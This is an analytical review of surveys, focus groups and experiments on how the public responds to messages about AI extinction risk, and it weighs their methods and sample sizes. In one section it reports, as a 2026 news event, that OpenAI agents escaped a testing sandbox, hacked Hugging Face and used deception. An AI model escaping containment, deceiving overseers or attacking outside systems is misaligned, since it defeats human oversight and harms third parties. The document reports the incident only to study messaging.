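The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times they saw it. In an invented example, a message about jobs is shown 3,540 times and gets 1,240 "most" picks and 530 "least" picks, so its score is (1,240 − 530) / 3,540, or 0.20. An extinction message shown equally often, with 600 "most" picks and 1,310 "least" picks, scores −0.20. If people picked at random, each message would get about 885 picks of each kind and score about zero.

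Sampling error is small here. Even if each respondent's repeated answers counted only once, the margin of error on a score of 0.20 would be about 0.04 either way.

The bigger problem is that the scores are relative. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the 18 scores must average about zero however good or bad the messages are. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a message would get it if everyone ignored it or if half the country loved it and half hated it.

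### Where extinction came

Jobs ranked first among the message themes, followed by children. The three messages about children also had the most similar scores, so the theme seems to work whatever the exact wording. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Respondents were more likely to pick the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk ranked last.

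In the abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". That overstates their result, since the theme came last or second-last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Other themes appealed more clearly to particular groups. Messages about jobs and children did best with people over 65 who have adult children, and women responded to the children theme more than men did. Inequality did best with people aged 25 to 34, and weapons of mass destruction with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

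The team also varied the tactic, or how a message made its point. Tactic mattered less than theme, but in messages about jobs and children, warning of a risk worked better than appealing to consensus or telling a story.

The themes are harms and the tactics are ways of delivering a message, so neither comparison ranks the moral arguments for taking extinction seriously. A consent message ("They never asked you") and an expected-value message ("5% of 8 billion is 400 million") would both belong to the existential risk theme, and an average for the theme would hide any difference between them. The inequality theme is the closest to a fairness frame because it concerns who gains from AI. But it was ranked against extinction as a separate harm, whereas a fairness message about extinction would combine the two. Its poor result is therefore only weak evidence that such a message would do badly.

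Three messages per theme is also very few. The mental health average fell sharply because of one message written in the voice of a user, which began "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt". Without it, the theme's average rises to zero. Three different extinction messages might have beaten mental health or inequality, but they would have had to score much higher to match jobs.

In the second ranking, participants rated their worries instead of choosing between them. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 Americans run in the same month by Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychology studies and tools for better decisions. The report names no outside funder, and Clearer Thinking recruited through its own platform, Positly. Participants read about 16 possible concerns in random order and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

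Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Job losses came fourth and superintelligence thirteenth, so extinction risk again ranked behind other concerns. The average score for superintelligence was still above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), as it was for every item except the suffering of AI systems. Many items in the middle of the list had overlapping margins of error, so thirteenth place isn't clearly different from several of the places above it.

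The short definition of superintelligence also said only that such a system might shape civilisation "in ways harmful to humanity". A random half of the participants read longer descriptions, and the one for superintelligence mentioned the end of all life on Earth. Those participants were 0.14 points more concerned on average across all 16 items, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Travis M. takes this as evidence that vivid detail doesn't raise concern, but with about 200 people in each group, it is better evidence against a large effect than against any effect.

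People who worried about one item also tended to worry about the others, and a single general level of concern accounted for about half the variation in answers. A MaxDiff ranking does not show this because it makes people choose between items.

Two items in the survey resemble the arguments about fairness and who decides. Concentration of power (a few people, companies or governments could gain control over society) ranked fifth, and inequality (the gains go mostly to the wealthy) ranked eleventh. More conservative participants worried somewhat less about inequality (a correlation of −0.22), but not noticeably less about concentrated power or superintelligence. Messages about concentrated power may therefore appeal across party lines more than messages about inequality. Neither item was about extinction, and the gap between fifth and eleventh place could be partly noise.

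### Why people might pass over extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the low ranking of extinction. The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people cling to their existing worldview, so a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might catch their attention and then lead them to dismiss it. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, which makes a rapid jump from chatbots to superintelligence seem absurd. The third is that people engage with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

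The survey recorded which messages people picked but not why. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms operate in messages about AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues' own ranking gives some reason to doubt the explanation about death. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet that theme ranked above inequality and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that international tensions raised its score. They also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced the public, and argue that its viewers had Hiroshima and the Second World War to refer to. That may be right, but it would mean that the problem is the lack of a reference point and that fear of death explains little of it.

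Exponential growth should matter only to messages that depend on speed. People can fear a machine that nobody can switch off even if they have no view on how quickly it improves.

The idea that people need a personal connection fits the success of messages about jobs and children much better, but Clearer Thinking's survey complicates it. 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. People evidently don't need a personal stake to worry, although they may need one to act.

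Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, and barely moved when governments met at Bletchley Park that November to discuss AI safety. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher, jumping after news reports about a Belgian man in April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III in October 2024 and 16-year-old Adam Raine in August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the Raine story, which apparently also caused a small bump in extinction searches that month.

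The timing suggests, though only weakly, that a teenager's death led people to look up regulation in a way that two years of extinction warnings had not. Google's charts show searches relative to the busiest point, so one large spike flattens the rest, and people often look up a story because it is on the news. The researchers call the data illustrative. The data also end a year before Coxon's posts.

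A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe the danger is real. This doubt came up in British focus groups for Diffusion's *UK Compass*, a study led by Daniel Stone, who studies political language. Diffusion held five online groups with 48 participants in April 2026. In one group, a parent called the loss-of-control argument "scaremongering" and compared it with the panic about computers failing in 2000. Another participant said you could just pull the plug out. A third thought it "silly that we'd become prisoners to AI".

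The three objected to the facts, and a different moral argument doesn't obviously answer that objection. None of them disputed that wiping out humanity would be wrong, or that companies ought to ask first. Telling the woman who would pull the plug that nobody asked her permission assumes what she denies. Three people in one group can't show how common her view is, but their comments do reveal an objection that a ranking would have recorded only as a "least compelling" pick.

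### A real incident succeeded where company leaders failed

If disbelief is the obstacle, campaigners need evidence. Some, like ControlAI in its petition, have relied on statements by the people building the technology. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious used dials to test that approach with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

The first-round script, tested on 28 and 29 July, gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

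One likely reason is that the people giving the warnings also sell AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build AI faster, critics hear hypocrisy or marketing, as about a quarter of Americans did in the Politico poll.

Between the rounds, the full story of a security incident came out. AI agents from OpenAI had escaped their sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) notes that the agents' actions would count as crimes if a human had committed them. In July, Fortune (2026) reported in a separate article, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

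For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident, including the deception involved. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", saying that risks that had looked like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

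This is the most useful finding in any of the focus groups, since it concerns the belief that all the moral arguments depend on. But it comes from comparing two scripts in two sets of sessions, and other things changed between them. The August script admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which set participants talking about *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been poorly received, with a claim that AI is dehumanising, which was received much better. Any of these changes, or three more weeks of news, could have made the audience more receptive. Engagious' summary omits the dial scores, the group sizes and who paid for the work.

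The incident could also lead listeners to different conclusions, such as that AI can slip out of human control, that OpenAI is careless, or that the public should have had a say before such a system existed. Engagious had expected only that scripts should start with familiar problems, such as jobs and data centres, and then move on to catastrophe. It still recommends that order, but now with the real incident in the middle as a bridge.

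The British groups responded similarly to familiar examples. One health worker was cautiously optimistic about AI in cancer scans but horrified by AI on TikTok. Stone concludes that people will consider distant risks if something they already know leads them to those risks. Before the summer of 2026, campaigners had few real examples of an AI system escaping control. Repeating the October 2025 rankings now might produce different results.

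### Messages with someone to blame

Before the focus groups, Diffusion tested five policy messages in a YouGov survey of 2,911 British adults between 27 November and 19 December 2025. Respondents moved a slider from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral, as they listened to a recording of each message, then rated the message again at the end. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), the full edition of the report, states that philanthropic money paid for the study and that no funder influenced the questions or the findings.

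| Message | What it called for | Slider after 10 seconds | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Consent and payment before AI companies use people's work | 61.8 | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator | Legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 61.4 | 72.7 |
| Workers | A seat at the table for workers and unions | 61.9 | 72.2 |
| Long-term risk | Human control over AI, with safeguards built now | 53.9 | Above 67.1 |
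| Innovation and growth | A pro-innovation approach with clear rules based on risk | 62.5 | 67.1 |

The long-term message, which warned of runaway AI, did worst while people were listening. It started and ended lowest, finishing at 66.1, and the average briefly dipped to 49.7 after the recording stopped. Once people had time to reflect, it recovered, and the innovation message fell to last place. Stone treats the slow start as a serious weakness for political communication. That is fair for a television advert, but a slow start matters less for a petition or an article that people can read twice.

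The recovery was strongest among the group Diffusion calls Alarmed Populists, the fifth of the public who worry most about AI and have almost no trust in government. They rated the long-term message 77 afterwards, close to their 79 for the independent regulator and well below their 84 for copyright, so runaway AI may still be a workable subject with this group. Diffusion also found that they were the most likely to describe AI in the language of myth and science fiction.

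A low slider position is also hard to interpret. Some groups moved the slider below 50 when the workers message described corporations replacing British staff with AI. Stone interprets this as dislike of the corporations and a sign that the message was working. People who moved the slider down during a description of runaway AI may likewise have been reacting to the prospect rather than the message. The dip to 49.7 is harder to explain this way because it came after the description had ended.

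The argument that did best was about copyright: AI companies take people's work without asking or paying. It is the closest thing to a consent argument in any of these tests. When the speaker said "that's not progress; it's robbery", the average rating rose 11.6 points in eight seconds, the steepest climb in the test. Respondents with very different views on business and regulation ended up giving almost the same ratings.

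The test doesn't establish that the same complaint would work for extinction, though an advocate could reasonably hope so, since a company that shouldn't use a novelist's book without permission presumably shouldn't risk the novelist's life without it either. Theft is familiar, most people already think it is wrong, and the remedy is easy to picture. Stone thinks the stronger messages shared a named actor, a concrete harm and a clear remedy, while the existential message raised the stakes so dramatically that they felt speculative. Because the copyright and long-term messages differed in subject, culprit and remedy, the result could mean that extinction is a weak subject or just that this message about it was poorly written.

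Diffusion also tested several narratives about who holds power over AI. Supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK liked the idea of using regulation to rein in billionaire technology owners, and a majority of Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business alternative. Diffusion also compared arguments about wealth and takeover with a case for innovation. Both beat the innovation case, and the takeover argument did slightly better than the wealth argument among the most populist groups. Diffusion did not test the two directly against each other, so this only hints that control may matter more to those voters than money.

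Most people in Britain already accept the premise of a fairness argument. In the same survey, 68% thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, and 10% thought it would mainly benefit working people and the middle class. Participants in every focus group returned to this point without prompting. Some participants in the American focus groups that Seismic held in 2025 made similar complaints. One, from Illinois, said that rich people and "tech bros" see only dollar signs. None of the participants in either country seems to have complained about bearing a risk of death so that somebody else could profit.

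Blaming a particular villain can also raise support for building AI at home, which campaigners for a worldwide pause don't want. Diffusion randomly assigned respondents to a neutral question about British AI or to versions about dependence on American companies or competition with China. The American version raised support for developing AI in Britain by 10 points, and the Chinese version raised it by 2.

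### From a strong reaction to an action

Stone bases a further claim about mobilisation on how the 48 focus-group participants reasoned. He coded 282 chains of thought, each leading from something a participant mentioned to a value they cared about, and sorted the participants by whether they still believed institutions could act. Those who began with the rich and powerful tended to end by demanding action, while those who began with AI itself, and with machines "outrunning us", tended to end in dread and resignation. Stone therefore advises campaigners to name the people responsible before describing the harm, and never to present AI as the one doing it.

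If this is right, it favours messages about company conduct, consent and fairness over expected-value ones, which can be made without blaming anyone. But the evidence is fragile. Stone did the coding himself, with an AI model as a cross-check. He classified only 13 participants as believing in action and 9 as resigned, and the other 26 were mixed. The direction of causation is also unclear, since people who already think politics can work may be more likely to blame somebody.

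Seismic's focus groups suggest that the message that wins a ranking won't necessarily mobilise people. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs messages won a ranking survey meant to find what would drive people to act, but many people treat the subject as a private problem, and nobody in the survey signed a petition or contacted a representative.

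Trippenbach and colleagues still recommend that campaigners start with jobs and children and use the resulting pressure to win broad rules, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. They had reasons to prefer this conclusion. The Seismic Foundation was already arguing in a July 2025 press release for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), its survey of more than 10,000 people, that the public sees AI as a threat to relationships and to children's chances of finding work. But the researchers say that warnings of mortal danger first moved them to act, so the ranking went against their own experience.

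They also admit that the plan could stall at narrow measures such as age limits for chatbots. If passed, these would do nothing about superintelligence but might satisfy the campaign's supporters.

The July round of Engagious' tests suggests that campaigners may be able to win policy support without settling the argument about extinction. Participants supported all six measures in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. The measures included federal testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, an emergency "kill switch" and tighter export controls on AI chips. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" as a general idea than of any specific measure, and some liberals doubted that the government could enforce the rules.

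People are likely to express more support in a moderated discussion, right after a persuasive script, than they would at home. Engagious also had no group that heard about the six measures without the rest of the script, so the participants may have liked the measures regardless of the script. A randomized trial, like the one Social Change Lab planned, can include such a group.

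## Experiments on whether arguments change belief in the risk

In focus groups, campaigners kept meeting people who didn't believe in the danger. Several researchers have shown people an article, a video or a short argument about AI and extinction to measure whether it changed their belief in the risk. The results range from almost no change to nearly four in five readers becoming more concerned, largely because the studies measured change differently.

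Most of the messages were arguments that the danger is real. They were not written to compare moral reasons for caring about it, so they are only indirect evidence on the four frames. The text that came closest to testing one of the frames gave experts' probability of extinction, which is one of the two parts of an expected-value argument.

### Asking readers whether they changed their minds

The quickest method is to show people a text and ask how it affected them. In a pilot study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Noah Wilson had 100 Americans each read one of four texts about catastrophic risk, 25 per text. The first summarized experts' fears. The second explained why an AI with a harmless goal, such as designing a nuclear power plant, might try to stop people switching it off before it finished. The third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company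 and has to hire an adult to run it. The fourth was a story in which people gradually lose control.

After about three minutes of reading, 79% of participants said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21% who were much more concerned. Wilson concluded that public perception is "highly tractable", meaning easy to shift.

But Wilson did not ask participants how concerned they were before they read the text. Suppose a reader's concern is 7 out of 10 both before and after. If they found the text alarming and agreed with it, they might still say it made them "more concerned", because that is a natural and polite answer. If every participant did this, the study would show a 100% success rate even though nobody's concern had changed.

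Participants also can't answer the question accurately, because they can't observe how concerned they would be if they had read something else. Only a comparison group can show that, and all four of Wilson's groups read something alarming. Twenty of the 100 participants were also Wilson's friends and relatives, who by Wilson's account had already heard months of talk about AI risk.

Wilson misreads an effect size of 0.228 as evidence of a moderate shift in concern. The statistic, Cohen's *f*, measures how far the four groups' averages differ from each other, so it would be zero if all four texts had raised concern equally. The loss-of-control story ranked highest and the explanation of harmful sub-goals lowest, but the differences between the texts were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.18).

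### Before and after, with no comparison group

Researchers can measure a change in belief without relying on people's own reports of it by asking the same question before and after a message. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes an early example from 2023. The Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of existential risks, ran ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch adults each. Participants listed events that could cause human extinction in the next century and gave a percentage for AI, then watched a video or read an article and answered again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

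An average of 40% of participants moved AI up their list of threats or added it, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the video or article. The Observatory counted these people as successes and everyone else as "no effect", including anyone who moved AI down, so a message that led more people to move AI down than up could still have scored well. Someone who has just watched Elon Musk warn about AI will also think of AI when asked to list threats a few minutes later, whether or not they are more worried.

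The material included a CNN clip of Stephen Hawking and articles from Vox, Salon and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Salon asked in its headline why we are "entrusting [AI's] development to tech CEOs", which is close to the consent and company-conduct frames. But the article also contained other material, so even a strong result for it couldn't be attributed to that complaint.

In a follow-up, *AI x-risk in the news*, people rated their concern from 0 to 10 before and after seeing coverage from various outlets. Average concern rose by 1.5 points after coverage from The Economist and CNN, 1.3 after Time and CNBC, and 0.7 to 0.9 after Fox News. The researchers suggest that trusted outlets are more persuasive, but each outlet ran a different story, so the stories could explain the gap just as well.

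Both tests were run when few people had heard the argument. More than 90% of participants in the Existential Risk Observatory's early research did not mention AI or robots when listing possible causes of extinction. The Observatory reports in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that awareness is now much more common and rising faster. The 2023 results could therefore be a poor guide to the present, because people new to the argument seem to be the easiest to persuade.

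The best evidence about newcomers comes from a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026, where the two speakers surveyed their own audience (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues, before the audience asked its own questions.

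Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but it could only land on the midpoint of a range. Most people (54 of the 89) did not change their answer.

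Those who did were mostly people who had known little about the subject:

| Had heard or read about the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Attendees' estimates changed much more when they were less familiar with the subject. Different starting points don't explain this, because familiar and unfamiliar attendees began with similar estimates. An argument plausibly has most effect on people who haven't heard it. But attendees described their earlier familiarity only in the second survey, after the talk. Those who learned a lot from it may well have decided that they had known little before, which would produce some of the same pattern.

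The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to attend an evening talk with "everyone dies" in the title, and 93% already agreed before it began that preventing AI extinction should be a global priority. Their median estimate of the risk beforehand was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey. Half of the roughly 180 people in the room are missing from the matched results, including 40 who answered the first survey but not the second. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the matched results would overstate the shift.

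There was also no comparison group, such as people who answered twice, an hour apart, before and after a lecture on something else. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report a higher number after hearing arguments for a higher number, though the poll was anonymous.

Experts' views also changed little in a study that did have a comparison group. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers. Each read one of four passages: Stuart Russell on the difficulty of giving machines the right goals, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, they rated nine statements, such as "We can always just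 turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the Aschenbrenner scenario and the WIRED article produced similar reactions. Field takes this as a sign that experts hold settled worldviews. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Russell's passage got the best ratings. One participant objected to a reading's extrapolation from past trends, citing the stock market as a case where trends don't reliably predict the future.

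### Eleven arguments, including one about music

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts tested single arguments rather than a whole case like the one the Harvard audience heard, partly to see whether the arguments its writers thought weakest would also fail with the public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four surveys of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main round. AI Impacts recruited participants through Positly, Clearer Thinking's platform.

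Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI, if developed, is to cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Ten of the arguments came from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The eleventh was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

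In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. Excluding the music text, estimates rose by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Under the Existential Risk Observatory's scoring rule, the 20% would have counted as successes, and the 15% would have been grouped with the 65% as "no effect".

Of the 500 people, about 100 moved up and 75 moved down. If each of those 175 had been equally likely to move either way, a gap at least that wide would occur roughly one time in fifteen. So the arguments probably raised belief in the risk a little, but the evidence isn't strong. The 1.3 points are also a change from before to after, not a treatment effect, because AI Impacts doesn't subtract any change that followed the music text.

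The arguments fell into rough groups by how much they raised the estimates:

| Result | Argument | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Human non-alignment | AI could give some people the power to create a future that most others would find catastrophic |
| Best | Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and spread access to them |
| Best | Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to make meaningful choices |
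| Middle | Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will have abilities superior to ours |
| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | People will build very capable AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare |
| Middle | Loss of control via inferiority | People will hand most decisions to AI because it makes better ones |
| Poor | Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how these systems work inside, so they are more likely to go wrong |
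| Poor | Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that can leave everyone worse off |
| Poor | Large impacts | AI will change society greatly, and great changes tend to bring great risks |
| Poor | Music (the control) | AI might contribute substantially to music production |
| Worst | Expert opinion | Well-placed experts give extinction or disempowerment a substantial probability |

AI Impacts noticed that the best three arguments are about ordinary human affairs getting out of control, while the middle three are about dangerous new agents. That matches the Quinnipiac University poll, in which more people feared humans misusing AI than AI acting on its own. The top argument, about a few people gaining the power to impose the future they want, also overlaps with complaints about who gets to decide, although it is a prediction, not a claim that anyone needs permission.

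The music text ranked third from the bottom at raising participants' probability estimates but third from the top for being compelling. AI Impacts takes this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell a real argument from random noise. But participants may have simply judged the claim the text made. AI probably will contribute to music, so the text may deserve a decent score, and most participants who gave it one could still see that it had nothing to do with extinction.

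People can find an argument compelling without becoming more convinced of the risk. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate of the risk from 26% to 0%. This is a reason for caution about rankings such as the Seismic Foundation's.

### Counterarguments and answer formats

In an early version of its experiment, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. This baffled AI Impacts, because many of those who lowered their estimate also called the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

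A split of 21 to 7 would happen by chance only about one time in eighty, so the evidence for this fall is stronger than the evidence for the rise in the main round, despite the tiny sample. It is less certain that the counterarguments caused the fall, because AI Impacts removed them between rounds instead of randomly assigning people to see them, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

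The replies were not especially technical. One objection to the second-species argument was that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't appear to dominate them. A reader could find the original argument quite good but the objection more convincing, and end up less worried than before.

Campaigners usually face counterarguments, so an experiment without them probably overstates how well their messages work. A commenter on AI Impacts' post suggested adding a response to each counterargument, hoping this would leave the effect of the argument itself. The Harvard event was somewhat similar, since Soares could answer Kestin's objections. Estimates there went up, but he had an hour and a sympathetic audience.

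The way participants entered their estimates also affected how much those estimates changed. AI Impacts gave people a text box, a slider or a set of buttons marked with ranges. Slider users' estimates changed more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Someone who means 12% both times might enter 12% and then 14%, and be counted as persuaded.

People changed their answers about as often with buttons as with the text box, which AI Impacts found surprising. Buttons should make fewer people appear to change their answers, because a range as wide as 5–25% hides a change from 10% to 20%.

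People also gave much lower starting estimates when they answered with buttons. Nathan Young, who ran the surveys with a colleague, suspects that the "less than 1%" and "1–5%" options made small numbers seem more acceptable. If buttons can change estimates that much, many participants can't have had a firm number in mind. An expected-value message relies on a person's estimate of the risk, which for many people seems to depend on the answer format.

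### When the experts' number is lower than the reader's

The expert argument did worst at raising estimates. AI Impacts found this interesting because people constantly use that argument in public to justify concern about extinction. ControlAI's petition, for example, depends on it.

One explanation is that participants lowered their estimates because the text they read cited a lower figure. According to a commenter, it mentioned experts who put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%) on human extinction". Across the surveys, the average starting estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. At least half the participants therefore started at more than double the experts' figure, so a text meant to alarm them may have reassured them.

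A hypothetical reader who starts at 30% might drop to 20% after learning that experts say 5%, while one who starts at 2% might rise to 4%. Both have sensibly moved towards the experts, but their average has fallen from 16% to 12%. Even if everyone moved only a tenth of the way from their own estimate to 5%, the average would fall from 24% to 22.1%. That drop of 1.9 points is larger than the arguments' average gain of 1.3 points.

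The explanation works arithmetically, but it can't be tested with the averages alone. If it is right, the people who lowered their estimates should mostly have started above 5%, and those who started below 5% should have tended to raise theirs. The fall should also have been smaller among people who answered with buttons, because they started lower. AI Impacts released the individual answers, so anyone can check these predictions, though perhaps only 15 or so of the people who read the expert text changed their estimate at all.

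A rival explanation is that people don't find experts convincing on this subject. When *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* appeared on the forum LessWrong, readers there also found expert opinion the least compelling argument. One replied that AI experts had a terrible forecasting record and gave dates 20 years apart if a researcher slightly changed the question. These readers were judging the argument rather than revising an estimate, so a low number can't have lowered their answers in the same way. But forum regulars who follow AI forecasting closely don't represent the public well.

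The 5% figure could also have weakened the argument for anyone who took the question to be whether AI will probably kill everyone, because they would see 5% as a reason to say no. A reader of AI Impacts' list pointed out that a 5% risk "clearly isn't trying to argue that it's likely".

Wilson's pilot weakly supports the first explanation. Its expert text also mentioned a 5% chance of extinction or another catastrophe, and it came neither first nor last of the four. Wilson didn't ask readers for a probability, so there was no estimate for the 5% to lower. This is barely evidence, because each text had only 25 readers and the expert text also had famous names and an open letter, which may have helped it.

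None of this shows that an expected-value message would fail, because the expert text gave only a probability. It didn't multiply that probability by 8 billion lives or explain why a 5% chance would be intolerable. Someone who read a full expected-value message might lower their estimate from 20% to 5% but decide, for the first time, that 5% is far too high. An experiment that measured only belief would count this as a failure, even though the message had worked as intended.

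Quoting a precise estimate of the risk is likely to reassure anyone who had feared a higher one. A consent message can avoid this problem because it doesn't need a precise number.

### Why 45 people can't settle the order

AI Impacts calls its work "a small and scrappy poll", and the small sample most weakens its ranking of the eleven arguments. If the 500 people were split evenly, about 45 would see each argument. At the overall rates, 9 of those 45 would raise their estimate of the risk and about 7 would lower it, a net gain of 2 people.

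Even if all eleven arguments were equally persuasive, chance would still push each net gain about 4 people above or below the average. The highest and lowest results would typically be about 12 people apart, perhaps a net gain of 8 and a net loss of 4. Chance alone would make one argument look impressive and another appear to have backfired.

Average changes are also sensitive to the few people who change their estimates by a lot. One person going from 26% to 0% lowers the average of a 45-person group by 0.6 points, nearly half the size of the overall rise.

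Combining similar arguments helps somewhat by giving larger samples. About 135 people read one of the three arguments about human affairs getting out of hand, and about as many read one of the three about dangerous new agents. But AI Impacts seems to have noticed this grouping after seeing the results, and almost any ranking contains some pattern that looks meaningful afterwards. The order of the eleven arguments is a reasonable source of hypotheses for a bigger experiment, and the most interesting is that the argument from expert opinion does poorly.

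### Headlines about catastrophe

Sample size is much less of a problem in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments that two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, meaning they publicly recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data.

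Participants were randomly assigned to see five headlines with opening text about existential risks, five about immediate harms, five about AI's benefits, or nothing. The headlines were real ones, rewritten by ChatGPT in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be.

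The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment, and by 0.25 points in the third. A rise of 0.28 points is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one step. This is the best evidence in these studies that a short message can raise belief in the danger, because the groups were large and random and the effect appeared twice.

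The effect is still modest, and it again depended on the answer format. The third experiment used a scale from 1 to 10, and the rise was 0.31 points, a much smaller share of a longer scale. That rise was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the 69 hypotheses they had registered across the three experiments. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of 69 tests would come out positive by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

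The capability question also mixed two beliefs, since participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone could believe that AI is capable of wiping out humanity without expecting it to happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. But the effects they report in the article for catastrophe are on the capability question, so it is unclear how much the headlines changed what people expected to happen.

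The researchers mainly wanted to test the common criticism that people who warn about extinction distract the public from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If that were true, people who read the existential headlines should have rated those harms lower than people who saw no headlines. In the first experiment, the headline readers rated AI's capability to cause those harms slightly higher, by 0.18 points out of 5. The third experiment found a smaller increase that could have been due to chance.

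Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence that warnings about extinction distract people from immediate harms, which seems fair. The critics' strongest evidence came from the second experiment, where readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the 10-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). But the same readers, if anything, thought those harms were more likely, and when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the impact question with a larger American sample, the difference was slightly in the opposite direction. Advocates who talk about extinction probably don't make people care less about deepfakes or lost jobs.

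Even after reading five headlines about catastrophe, participants thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This agrees with the American ranking exercises.

Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as the impact of immediate harms, if either were to occur. This result is awkward for expected-value arguments, which depend on extinction being enormously worse than the other harms on the list. The rating scale may partly explain it. Someone who gives mass unemployment an 8 can give extinction at most a 10, only a quarter more, even if they think it is a million times worse.

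## Experiments on policy support and willingness to act

Someone can accept that AI might kill everyone and still do nothing about it, so several experiments have measured whether messages make people support a policy or take action. The largest experiments either compared messages about extinction with messages about other harms, or compared moral arguments about harms other than extinction.

### Eleven harms and one petition

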